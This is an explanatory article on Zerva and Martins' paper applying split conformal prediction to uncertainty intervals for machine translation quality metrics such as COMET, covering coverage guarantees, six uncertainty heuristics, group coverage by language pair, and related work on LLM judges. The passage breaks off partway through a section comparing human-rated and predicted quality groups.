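# Zerva and Martins on conformal prediction for machine translation evaluation

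## What problem does the paper address, and how does conformal prediction work?

Software that scores the quality of translations can also put a margin of error around each score. In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Chrysoula Zerva and André Martins test how reliable these margins are and find that most methods make them too narrow. They correct this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of human-rated examples to resize the margins so that they contain the human rating as often as the user asks, for instance 90% of the time.

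Zerva and Martins both work at the Instituto de Telecomunicações and the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. Martins also works at Unbabel, the translation company whose researchers built COMET, the main scoring system they test. They tested only COMET in the preprint, Zerva and Martins (2023), which appeared in June 2023. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published a longer version, with three more systems, in November 2024.

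### Translation metrics and human ratings

A translation metric is a model that predicts the rating a human would give to a machine translation. BLEU, the best known of the older, cruder metrics, counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with a reference, a human translation of the same text. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) argued that such counts were no longer reliable, because neural translation systems produce good translations that aren't word-for-word.

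COMET takes the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference as input. A pretrained multilingual language model turns each of them into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the sentence. COMET multiplies the translation's vector, element by element, with the source's and the reference's separately, and also takes the absolute differences. These products and differences, together with the vectors of the translation and the reference, go into a small neural network that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between that number and the human score. A variant called COMET-QE doesn't use the reference. Researchers call this quality estimation, and it is the usual setting in practice because people who need a machine translation seldom have a human one.

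Rei and colleagues trained their own models on several kinds of human judgement, including the amount of editing a translation needed and a weighted count of its errors. Zerva and Martins train COMET on direct assessment scores, which are human ratings of a translation on a quality scale. Some raters are stricter than others, so the paper uses scores standardised for each annotator. Each standardised score is the original rating minus that annotator's average, divided by that annotator's standard deviation, a measure of spread. A score of 0 equals the annotator's average, and a score of 0.4 is 0.4 standard deviations above it.

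A predicted quality score is often not enough to decide what to do with a translation. Suppose a company publishes a machine translation automatically if a human would rate it above 0, and sends everything else to an editor. Two translations both get a predicted score of 0.4. On texts like the first, the metric is usually within 0.1 of the human rating, so the company can publish. On texts like the second, it is often off by 0.6, so the true rating could well be negative and an editor should look. The scores alone don't show this difference. Zerva and Martins discuss this sort of decision in translation on the fly, where someone must choose whether a text needs human editing. This year's Conference on Machine Translation, WMT26 (2026), has since made the choice a competition task, asking participants to pick out the segments that could go to readers with no further human work.

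Metrics have changed since the paper appeared. The WMT conference compares them each year by how well they agree with human ratings. In 2025 it merged its separate competitions for metrics and quality estimation, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The entrants now range from models like COMET to large language models, some fine-tuned to output scores and others prompted to act as judges. In 2025 the language models did best at ranking whole translation systems, while older reference-based metrics did best on single segments. In 2026 the best language-model judges led on both. In WMT26 results that the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) reproduces in *Hy-MT3*, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a segment-level agreement of 0.736 with human ratings, compared with 0.610 for the 2022 version of COMET. The human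 ratings have changed too. WMT last collected monolingual direct assessments in 2022, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), and most of its annotators now mark the errors in a translation before they score it.

### Coverage and width

Below, an interval is the range in which a method predicts the human rating will lie. The paper calls this a "confidence interval". Statisticians usually use that term for a range around an unknown fixed quantity, such as a population average, and call a range for a single new observation, such as a human rating, a "prediction interval".

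Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the human rating. If a metric attaches 90% intervals to 1,000 translations, about 900 of the human ratings should lie inside them. Width is the distance between the two ends of an interval, and Zerva and Martins report its average over the test set. Neither figure means much without the other, because an interval that spans the entire rating scale has perfect coverage but is useless, and a very narrow one looks precise but mostly misses the human rating. It makes sense to compare methods at the same coverage and prefer the one with narrower intervals.

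To build an interval, one needs an estimate of how far the metric's score for an input x may be off. Several methods supply such an estimate, called an uncertainty heuristic and written δ(x). One method trains several copies of the metric from different random starting points and measures how much their scores for the same translation differ. Such a heuristic may rank translations quite well from easy to hard and still give values that are consistently too large or too small, because the copies can give similar scores that are all far from the human rating.

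### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, starting in the late 1990s. Zerva and Martins use its simplest and most common form, split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to train the model and to size the intervals. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) describe conformal prediction as a general way to convert any model's heuristic notion of uncertainty into a rigorous one.

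The user starts with a trained metric, which gives a prediction ŷ(x), and a heuristic δ(x). The user also picks an error rate α, the share of misses to tolerate; α = 0.1 corresponds to 90% coverage.

1. Hold out n human-rated translations that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute the non-conformity score s = |y − ŷ(x)| / δ(x), where y is the human rating. This is the error divided by the uncertainty heuristic.
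3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call it the multiplier, q̂.
4. For a new translation, give the interval from ŷ(x) − q̂δ(x) to ŷ(x) + q̂δ(x).

A non-conformity score of 2 means that the distance between the human rating and the prediction was twice the heuristic estimate, δ. The multiplier therefore corrects δ by scaling it enough to cover about 90% of the calibration examples.

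With a calibration set of n = 19 translations and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 2, a new translation with a predicted rating of ŷ = 0.4 and a heuristic of δ = 0.3 gets the interval 0.4 ± 2 × 0.3, or −0.2 to 1.0. Another translation with the same prediction but δ = 0.1 gets the interval 0.2 to 0.6. The company that publishes anything above 0 can now tell the two apart, because only the second interval lies wholly above that threshold.

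The multiplier q̂ is the same for every translation, so all the variation in width comes from δ. The overall scale of δ doesn't matter. If a method halved every δ, every non-conformity score would double, q̂ would double too, and the intervals would stay the same. Only the relative sizes of δ matter, and they should be larger for translations on which the metric errs more.

Conformal prediction can't give a useful interval when the calibration set is too small. With eight examples and a 90% target, step 3 requires the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. The convention is to set q̂ to infinity, which makes the interval the whole number line. A finite interval at this target requires at least nine examples.

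The intervals need not be symmetric around the prediction. A method may supply two heuristics, δ₋ for how far the rating might fall below the prediction and δ₊ for how far it might rise above. Conformal prediction then divides each calibration error by the heuristic for the side on which the rating fell, and the interval runs from ŷ − q̂δ₋ to ŷ + q̂δ₊. Zerva and Martins use this form with quantile regression, which learns the lower and upper ends of the range separately.

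### Why the guarantee holds

The procedure doesn't test how good the metric or its heuristic is, and the coverage guarantee holds even if both are poor. Angelopoulos and Bates give the full proof, which essentially consists of counting ranks.

If the new translation already had its human rating, we could compute its non-conformity score as we did for the calibration examples. The interval contains the rating exactly when this score is at most q̂, because |y − ŷ| ≤ q̂δ and |y − ŷ|/δ ≤ q̂ are the same inequality. So the probability of coverage is the probability that the new score is at most the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores.

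This step relies on the method's one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, and so are some kinds of dependent data. Under exchangeability, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores, so each rank has a probability of 1/20. The score is at or below q̂ if it has one of the 18 lowest ranks, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. If the user had taken the 17th score as q̂ instead, the coverage would have been 85%.

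For other values of n and α the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1). Rounding up cannot push this below 1−α, and it adds less than 1 to the numerator, which gives a bound on each side:

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the rating) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

The bounds on coverage are 90% and 95% with 19 calibration examples, and 90% and about 90.1% with 1,000. A user with a reasonably large calibration set therefore gets coverage at or just above the level requested.

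The upper bound is guaranteed only when no scores are tied. If all examples had the same score, the new score would always equal q̂ and coverage would be 100%. The lower bound holds even with ties. Zerva and Martins state both bounds without the no-ties condition, but the omission matters little here because a neural network's predictions and heuristics are long decimals that seldom produce identical ratios. Angelopoulos and Bates also note that adding a tiny amount of random noise would break any ties.

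The argument uses only ranks, so it doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Statisticians therefore call the method distribution-free. If the heuristic δ were pure noise, the intervals would still reach 90% coverage, but some would be wide where the metric was accurate and others narrow where it was not, so they wouldn't help anyone decide which translations to check.

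### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only on average over inputs, a property called marginal coverage. Intervals that contained every rating for 90% of the translations and none for the other 10% would still meet the target. Zerva and Martins find that coverage falls below 90% for some language pairs and quality levels.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. A user has only one such set, and it may contain unusually easy examples, which makes q̂ too small for later examples. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage when the examples are independent draws. For n = 19 and α = 0.1, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in twelve gives a true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 examples, the coverage typically lies between 88%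 and 92%, which is the basis for the common advice, repeated by Zerva and Martins, to use about that many.

Exchangeability is easy to arrange in an experiment by shuffling a single dataset and splitting it in two, but it is much harder to ensure in use. A company might calibrate on news articles and then translate customer emails, or switch to a new translation system that makes different mistakes. The human ratings can shift too. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, faced a similar problem at WMT26, although they were not using conformal prediction. They had to choose the score above which a translation counts as error-free, but could tune that threshold only on data from earlier years, and the 2026 test had new language pairs and a new rating procedure. They could not know in advance whether the old threshold would still be suitable. A multiplier from an old calibration set carries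 the same risk, because the rank argument no longer applies once the new examples differ systematically from the old ones.

Finally, the interval is meant to contain a human rating, which is itself a noisy measure of quality. For *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a single translation averaged 15.57 points. If ratings were normally distributed with that spread, even an interval centred on the true mean would have to be about 51 points wide to contain another annotator's score 90% of the time. This width overstates the problem for the data in Zerva and Martins's paper, because some of the variation comes from annotators being stricter or more lenient than others, and standardising each annotator's scores removes much of that part. Rating procedures can reduce the noise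 that remains. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed annotators several translations of the same document at once and got less noisy ratings than from the usual practice of judging each translation in isolation.

Conformal prediction treats the ratings it is given as the truth. Noisy ratings in the calibration set produce larger errors, a larger multiplier and wider intervals, even where the metric has scored the translation correctly. If a rater overlooks a serious mistranslation and gives it a high mark, an interval containing that mark counts as a success.

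## How far off were the earlier uncertainty estimates, and what did conformal prediction correct?

Zerva and Martins compare six uncertainty heuristics, which differ in how they estimate the error and in how far they underestimate it.

### Six uncertainty heuristics

*Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first two for COMET. **Monte Carlo dropout** uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but this method leaves it on and scores the same translation 100 times with different units missing. The mean of the 100 scores is the prediction, and their standard deviation, σ, is the uncertainty estimate. **Deep ensembles** use the mean and standard deviation of scores from five copies of the metric, each trained from a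 different random starting point.

Two more come from a 2022 paper by Zerva, Glushkova, Rei and Martins. In **heteroscedastic regression**, a single model outputs both a predicted rating μ and a variance σ². Training minimises

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the human rating. A larger σ² shrinks the first term, so the model pays less for a big error if it has predicted high uncertainty, but the second term penalises high uncertainty everywhere. For an error of a given size, the loss is lowest when σ equals that error.

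**Direct uncertainty prediction** uses two models. The first is an ordinary metric, which researchers run on human-rated translations it didn't see in training to record how far its scores fall from the human ratings. The second model learns to predict the size of these errors from the texts and the first model's score.

All four methods treat the rating as normally distributed around the prediction. About 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.64 standard deviations of its centre, so Zerva and Martins set δ to 1.64σ for a 90% interval.

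**Quantile regression** drops the normality assumption. It is a standard statistical method from the 1970s, but Zerva and Martins knew of no earlier use in translation evaluation. For each input, the model learns to predict the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the rating, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th. To learn the percentile at level τ, it minimises the pinball loss, which multiplies the size of the error by τ when the output is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.95, the loss penalises an output that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the output rises until only about 5% of ratings lie above it.

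Zerva and Martins devised the sixth heuristic, which applies only to COMET-QE, the version of COMET that doesn't use a reference translation. They score the translation as usual, then swap the source and the translation and score the pair again. The difference between the two scores is δ. They took the idea from back-translation, which checks a translation by translating it back into the original language, but their method generates no new text and needs no extra training.

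### Coverage before and after correction

Zerva and Martins trained the metrics on direct assessment scores from the WMT conferences of 2017 to 2019 and tested them on the 2020 data. These cover 16 language pairs, nine into English and seven from English. Besides COMET and COMET-QE, they tested UniTE, which uses the source and a reference as COMET does, and BLEURT, which compares the translation only with the reference. They repeatedly drew a random calibration set from the 2020 data and measured coverage on the rest, aiming for 90%.

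The table gives the results for COMET. The coverage figures come from the published paper and are averages over ten runs. The widths come from the preprint, which reports them as numbers.

| Heuristic | Coverage before correction | After ordinary calibration | After conformal prediction | Width after conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 2.63 |
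| Deep ensembles | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 3.07 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 82.0% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 2.30 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 86.0% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 2.49 |
| Quantile regression | 77.8% | – | 90.2% | 2.41 |

All five heuristics gave intervals that were too narrow, but by very different amounts. A 90% interval from dropout missed the human rating about three times out of four, while one from direct prediction missed it one time in seven. Dropout and ensembles measure only how much versions of the same metric disagree, so they don't capture the errors that all versions share or the noise in the ratings. The other three methods learn from human ratings, so their estimates include the metric's mistakes and the raters' inconsistency. Zerva and Martins suggest a similar reason for the high coverage of direct prediction and heteroscedastic regression.

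The pattern was much the same for the other three metrics. Quantile regression did noticeably worse on BLEURT than direct prediction and heteroscedastic regression. The score that swaps source and translation had low coverage on COMET-QE but still beat dropout and ensembles.

Conformal prediction brought every method's coverage to about 90%. Theory predicts this when the calibration and test examples come from the same pool, so the result mainly confirms that the procedure works as designed. The 91.3% for ensembles is a little high, because with 1,000 calibration examples, chance alone should move the average of ten runs no more than about 0.6 points from 90%. The cause may be that Zerva and Martins sampled the calibration set uniformly from each language pair. If that means they took equal numbers from pairs of unequal size, the calibration and test sets had slightly different mixes of languages.

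### Why ordinary calibration fell short

The rival correction in the table adjusts the uncertainty estimates to minimise the expected calibration error. To compute this error, one builds intervals at several confidence levels γ, such as 50% and 90%, and measures the share of ratings that each set of intervals actually contains, acc(γ). The expected calibration error is the average gap over the M levels:

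ECE = (1/M) Σ |acc(γ) − γ|

Zerva and Martins follow Glushkova and colleagues in adjusting σ with a linear transformation chosen to minimize this average. The adjustment raised coverage for dropout and ensembles but lowered it from 82.0% to 68.3% for heteroscedastic regression and from 86.0% to 66.1% for direct prediction.

A correction can do this because it minimises an average over all levels, and the user may care about only one of them. Suppose a method's 50% intervals contain 74% of the ratings and its 90% intervals contain 86%. The gaps are 24 and 4 points, so the calibration error, their average, is 14. Both sets of intervals narrow when σ shrinks. If shrinking σ lowers their coverage to 52% and 70%, the gaps become 2 and 20 points and the calibration error falls to 11, but the 90% intervals now miss more than twice as many ratings as before. This can happen when most errors are small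 compared with σ and a few are very large, a pattern that a normal distribution doesn't fit.

There may also be a simpler explanation, which is that the intervals reached only one calibrated standard deviation to each side, instead of 1.64. All four calibrated figures lie close to 68%, the share of a normal distribution within one standard deviation of its mean. The paper describes its 90% intervals with the factor of 1.64, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the comparison makes ordinary calibration look worse than it is. For a symmetric variant of quantile regression, the published paper gives a calibrated coverage of 49.0% and the preprint gives 69.0%. One is presumably a misprint, and the preprint's figure fits the pattern better.

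Conformal prediction avoids the problem by calibrating for a single coverage level. A user who also wants 80% intervals has to compute a second multiplier. The best heuristic can also change with the level. Zerva and Martins found that quantile regression did well for targets of 80% and above, but its balance of coverage and width got worse at lower targets.

### The price in width

The table gives interval widths in standard deviations of the human ratings. Even the narrowest intervals, from heteroscedastic regression, span 2.30 standard deviations on average, or about 1.15 on each side of the prediction. A translation with a predicted rating of 0.4 would typically get an interval from −0.75 to 1.55, which includes ratings for both below-average and very good translations.

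If ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 90% interval that didn't depend on the translation would run from −1.64 to 1.64, a width of about 3.3. The intervals from heteroscedastic regression are about 30% narrower than this, and those from ensembles only 7% narrower. Real ratings aren't exactly normal, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that COMET and its heuristics narrow down the rating of a single translation only moderately.

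The intervals looked much more precise before correction. Dividing the corrected width by q̂ gives the original width. With the preprint's q̂ of 8.01, dropout's intervals were originally about 0.33 standard deviations wide. Heteroscedastic regression had a q̂ of 1.31 and an original width of about 1.76 standard deviations. Dropout's intervals were therefore about a fifth as wide, which users might have taken for greater accuracy.

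### Does a low multiplier identify the better heuristic?

Zerva and Martins also propose using q̂ to choose between heuristics. They observe that heuristics with a low q̂ tend to have a higher correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error. They argue that q̂ is an efficient way to find the most suitable heuristic because it requires only a calibration set.

The problem with this argument is that the overall scale of δ affects q̂ but not the corrected intervals, so a heuristic can have a low q̂ just because its values are large. Dropout's q̂ is about six times that of heteroscedastic regression, for example, but its corrected intervals are only 14% wider. Here, q̂ measures how badly scaled each method's original estimates were, since all except the swapped score were set up to give 90% intervals and would have had a q̂ of about 1 if they had succeeded.

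A heuristic that tracks the error poorly does widen the intervals. If δ is very small for a translation on which the metric makes an ordinary error, the non-conformity score is huge. Enough such cases raise q̂, which widens the intervals for all translations. But this effect depends on how δ varies between translations, and q̂ combines it with the overall scale of δ.

The reported correlations show how often the shortcut fails. Each cell below gives q̂, followed by the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error.

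| Heuristic | COMET | BLEURT | UniTE | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.08 / 0.04 | 38.72 / 0.29 | 45.50 / 0.02 | 15.00 / −0.11 |
| Deep ensembles | 6.99 / 0.07 | 13.92 / 0.18 | 18.02 / 0.04 | 11.75 / 0.02 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 1.29 / 0.24 | 1.31 / 0.28 | 1.36 / 0.17 | 1.12 / 0.23 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 1.11 / 0.27 | 0.89 / 0.33 | 1.66 / 0.23 | 0.09 / 0.29 |
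| Quantile regression | 1.28 / 0.34 | 1.23 / 0.33 | 1.56 / 0.35 | 1.28 / 0.20 |
| Swapped source and translation | – | – | – | 11.77 / 0.13 |

For COMET, UniTE and COMET-QE, methods with a q̂ above 5 also have a low correlation with the error. The clearest exception is BLEURT, where dropout has a q̂ of 38.72, about 30 times that of heteroscedastic regression, but a slightly higher correlation (0.29 against 0.28). Dropout's correlation there is also higher than that of ensembles, whose q̂ is much lower. Among the three methods with a low q̂, a lower value doesn't reliably go with a higher correlation either. On UniTE, heteroscedastic regression has the lowest q̂ and the weakest correlation of the three. The q̂ of 0.09 for direct prediction on COMET-QE looks wrong, because it would mean that the original intervals were about 11 times too wide, whereas the paper describes the change in width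 for this method as moderate.

Comparing average widths at the same coverage would be a better test, and it needs no more human ratings than computing q̂ does. It can also favor a different method than the correlations do. On COMET, quantile regression has the highest correlation with the error, but heteroscedastic regression has the narrowest intervals. Width depends on the accuracy of each method's own predictions as well as on δ.

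Even the best correlation in the table, 0.35, accounts for only about 12% of the variation in error size. Zerva and Martins don't include a baseline that sets δ to the same value for every translation, which would give all intervals the same width. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much each heuristic narrows the intervals, or whether dropout on COMET narrows them at all.

### Calibrating on one dataset and testing on another

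The metrics in these experiments scored translations from a later year than their training data. But the calibration examples came from the same 2020 pool as the test examples, so the experiments did not test the multipliers on translations from a later year than the calibration data.

Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, tried both matched and mismatched calibration data. He used a different WMT 2020 dataset, mostly Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs. His variant of conformal prediction outputs a probability distribution for the rating, which gives an interval at any confidence level. Its heuristic for uncertainty is the distance between a translation and its nearest neighbours in the training data. The baseline was a normal distribution with the same variance for every translation.

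He first shuffled the data and split it at random. The conformal method had a lower expected calibration error than the baseline on all six pairs, at 1.1 to 2.1 points compared with 2.8 to 13.9. He then used the organisers' original training, validation and test sets, where the distribution of ratings can differ between sets. In the Estonian–English data, for example, it clearly differed between the training and test sets.

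On these original splits, the conformal method's calibration error rose for every language pair. It was worse than the simple baseline for three of the six (1.58 against 1.31 points for English–Chinese, 2.78 against 1.65 for Estonian–English, and 4.03 against 3.20 for Sinhala–English) and better for the other three. The advantage of conformal prediction over a crude method can therefore disappear when the calibration data no longer match the test data. However, the gaps are small and come from a single split, and the calibration error averages over 50 confidence levels, so it doesn't show how far coverage fell at 90%.

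Giovannotti's intervals were also wide. In the Estonian–English data, the rating scale from 0 to 100 corresponds to standardised scores from −2.8 to 1.4, a range of 4.2. One interval he discusses is 2.46 wide, about 59% of that range.

### Newer evaluators

Later work has reduced the computation needed to estimate uncertainty. In *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2026) built Instant Confidence COMET, a reference-free metric that outputs a score and an estimate of its own error in a single run. Its training loss is the squared error of the score plus the squared error of the error estimate. The second term adjusts only the error estimate, so the model can't reduce its loss by making its scores worse but easier to predict.

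Zouhar and colleagues tested it on 116,000 segments from WMT 2023. The best version's error estimates had a correlation of 0.228 with the actual errors, compared with 0.216 for direct prediction, which needs two models. The best version's scores agreed with human ratings about as well as ordinary COMET's. Dropout with 100 runs reached a correlation of 0.333 with its errors, but it took 100 times as much computation and its scores were less accurate.

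Dropout did far better here than in Zerva and Martins, who report a correlation of −0.11 for COMET-QE. The two studies used different training and test data, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the errors of a weaker metric may be easier to predict. They also failed to reproduce the heteroscedastic model, which gave the narrowest intervals for COMET in the preprint. Their version's correlation with the errors was only 0.206, which they attribute to software changes rather than the method. The ranking of the heuristics therefore seems to depend a good deal on the setting. Zouhar and colleagues report correlations, not coverage or width, and their error estimate would still need a conformal step to give intervals with guaranteed coverage.

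Other researchers have applied conformal prediction to language models used as judges, although not yet to judges of translation. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods on models that rate texts from 1 to 5. The methods took as input the probabilities the judge assigned to each rating. The researchers used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

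On 1,600 summaries rated by GPT-4o mini, R2CCP, the method they considered the best compromise, came close to the 90% coverage target. Its intervals for factual consistency were 0.69 points wide and covered 90.9% of the human ratings. Its intervals for coherence covered 89.6% but were 2.62 points wide, about two thirds of the four-point range. On four reasoning datasets of around 200 examples each, R2CCP covered only 84% to 86%, and another method covered as little as 69%.

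Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small datasets led to poor calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the coverage guarantee holds on average over random splits, however small the calibration set. The procedure may have broken one of the guarantee's conditions, for instance by fitting the interval model and computing the multiplier on the same examples. Rounding the ends of the intervals to the nearest possible ratings recovered some of the lost coverage, because many of the missed ratings lay just outside the intervals. R2CCP's coverage on the reasoning data rose to between 87% and 90%.

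*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extended the approach to several language-model judges, and *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) applied it to models that judge answers about images. With the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B, R2CCP reached 90.0% coverage on a scale from 1 to 5, but its intervals were 3.05 points wide on average, about three quarters of the range. After rounding, methods based on quantile regression gave every answer the interval from 1 to 5, which is uninformative because it always contains the human rating.

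## Does the 90% guarantee hold for every language pair and quality level?

The 90% guarantee applies only to marginal coverage, which is an average over all translations. Group coverage, the coverage within one group of translations, can be lower. Suppose the intervals contain the human rating for 95% of the translations in a group that makes up 80% of the data, but for only 70% of the rest. Marginal coverage is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the method meets its target even though its intervals miss 30% of the ratings in the smaller group.

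Uneven coverage disadvantages groups with too much coverage as well as those with too little. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) imagines a predictor with a stated error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and for no women. Its predictions for men fail twice as often as promised, and its predictions for women are wider than a 5% error rate requires.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every single input

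Ideally, the interval for each particular translation would have a 90% chance of containing its rating:

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x

Here C(x) is the interval for x and Y is its human rating. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. If a method achieves this for every possible distribution, its intervals must be infinitely long at inputs that have zero probability of occurring exactly. In Vovk's version of the theorem, the interval at almost any of these inputs is infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

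The calibration set almost never contains the exact input x. Ratings of other inputs are informative about x only if similar inputs get similar ratings, and a method that makes no assumptions can't rely on that. Without that assumption, the ratings at x could take any value, so the interval has to include every possible rating.

Strictly speaking, texts are discrete, so any given sentence has some chance of recurring. The theorem allows an exception for inputs that recur, because one can calibrate on ratings of that input alone. A 90% interval requires at least nine ratings of the same translation, and someone with that many ratings has little need for a metric.

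In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) tried a weaker goal of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs, however one defines the group. (This δ is unrelated to the uncertainty heuristic.) For groups of at least 10%, a crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99%. The intervals then miss 1% of all ratings, and even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the data, coverage there is still 90%. Such intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better.

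Coverage is attainable for groups the user fixes in advance, such as language pairs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a group, unlike a single input, appears many times in the data. The user splits the calibration set by group and computes a separate multiplier q̂ₖ for each group k. The rank argument then applies within each group, because a new Tamil–English translation, for example, is exchangeable with the Tamil–English examples in the calibration set.

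*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) still lists group coverage among the partial ways around the impossibility result. Another is to choose a function h of the input and require coverage to average 90% when the inputs are weighted by h. If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this is the same as group coverage.

### Coverage by language pair

Zerva and Martins first used one multiplier for all 16 language pairs and measured coverage within each pair. Seven languages appear in both directions. Each cell below gives the percent coverage for translation out of English, then into English.

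| Language | Quantile regression | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensembles | Heteroscedastic regression | Direct uncertainty prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.4 / 86.1 | 98.3 / 83.3 | 99.1 / 86.8 | 91.9 / 88.6 | 94.5 / 82.7 |
| Czech | 98.2 / 89.0 | 95.9 / 87.1 | 93.9 / 88.4 | 87.5 / 89.8 | 93.1 / 87.5 |
| German | 97.3 / 88.0 | 97.1 / 88.8 | 92.5 / 86.7 | 86.3 / 89.6 | 92.7 / 90.2 |
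| Japanese | 99.0 / 88.3 | 97.8 / 85.6 | 98.7 / 92.1 | 88.6 / 91.0 | 97.2 / 88.7 |
| Polish | 97.7 / 86.2 | 94.8 / 83.3 | 91.4 / 82.5 | 88.2 / 87.3 | 91.4 / 84.9 |
| Russian | 97.4 / 85.1 | 95.8 / 82.8 | 93.6 / 83.1 | 86.2 / 87.9 | 92.6 / 88.8 |
| Tamil | 97.0 / 79.3 | 95.2 / 80.9 | 94.9 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.8 | 85.8 / 88.3 |

With dropout, coverage averages 90.0% across the 16 language pairs but ranges from 80.9% for Tamil–English to 98.3% for English–Chinese. It is above 90% for all seven pairs out of English and below 90% for all nine pairs into English. The split is the same with quantile regression. With ensembles, coverage is below 90% for six of the nine pairs into English. Coverage is too low when a pair's errors are large relative to the heuristic's uncertainty estimates, but Zerva and Martins don't explain why this happens for translation into English.

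Zerva and Martins name direct uncertainty prediction as the one method without this pattern, and in the preprint they call it the most balanced across languages. Their figures contradict this. Direct prediction averages 92.5% coverage from English and 86.0% into English, and its 78.6% for Pashto–English is the lowest of any method on any pair. The description fits heteroscedastic regression much better, since it averages 88.3% from English and 90.1% into English, and all its figures lie between 86.2% and 94.3%. Both versions of the paper print the same numbers, so either the text names the wrong method or two column headings are swapped.

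Separate multipliers removed most of the imbalance. With dropout, coverage rose from 80.9% to 90.1% for Tamil–English and fell from 98.3% to 89.0% for English–Chinese. The fall for English–Chinese is also an improvement, because a smaller multiplier makes the intervals narrower. Across all five heuristics and 16 pairs, coverage was now between 87.7% and 91.7%. Theory predicts this result, as it does for marginal coverage.

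### Sorting numerical attributes into bins

Attributes such as sentence length have no natural groups, so Zerva and Martins adapt a binning method from Boström and Johansson's *Mondrian conformal regressors* (2020). They sort the calibration examples by the attribute, cut the sorted list into bins of at least 100 examples, and compute a multiplier for each bin. A new translation gets the multiplier of the bin its value falls into.

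Zerva and Martins apply this to four attributes, using dropout on COMET as their main example:

- **Sentence length**, in source tokens, made little difference. Coverage deviated slightly from 90% for very short sentences.
- **Syntactic complexity**, which counts the grammatical phrases in a parse of the source sentence, made little difference either. Coverage dropped a little for the most complex sentences.
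- **Predicted quality** mattered most. According to the text, coverage fell below 50% for scores of −1.5 or lower.
- **Uncertainty level**, the heuristic's own estimate, also mattered. Coverage dropped where the estimate was low.

Separate multipliers brought coverage close to 90% across the bins for predicted quality and uncertainty. With direct prediction and quantile regression, coverage was less imbalanced to begin with, even at extreme values.

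Zerva and Martins attribute the drop at low uncertainty to the skewed distribution of the dropout estimates. The weak correlation between those estimates and the actual errors probably contributes too. It is only 0.04 on COMET, so errors are about as large when the estimated uncertainty is low as when it is high. Using one multiplier for all translations then makes the low-uncertainty intervals too narrow and the high-uncertainty intervals too wide. A separate multiplier for each bin can compensate, since the low-uncertainty bins get a larger one. Boström and Johansson proposed binning with the same problem in mind, because scaling intervals by a difficulty estimate works poorly if the estimate contains little information about the true error.

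The guarantee strictly holds only for bins fixed in advance. Toccaceli (2026) notes in *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* that choosing the bin edges from the data mildly violates exchangeability, and that the violation shrinks as bins grow. His method uses the outcomes to place the edges, whereas the edges for all four attributes above depend only on the inputs and the metric's outputs, so the effect here should be small.

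### Human-rated quality and predicted quality

The two versions of the paper define quality groups differently, and this changes what their results mean.

In the preprint, Zerva and Martins grouped translations by their human rating. Coverage fell below 50% for translations rated −1.5 or lower. Separate multipliers raised coverage, but it remained far from 90% for the worst translations, with a similar pattern for the very best ones.

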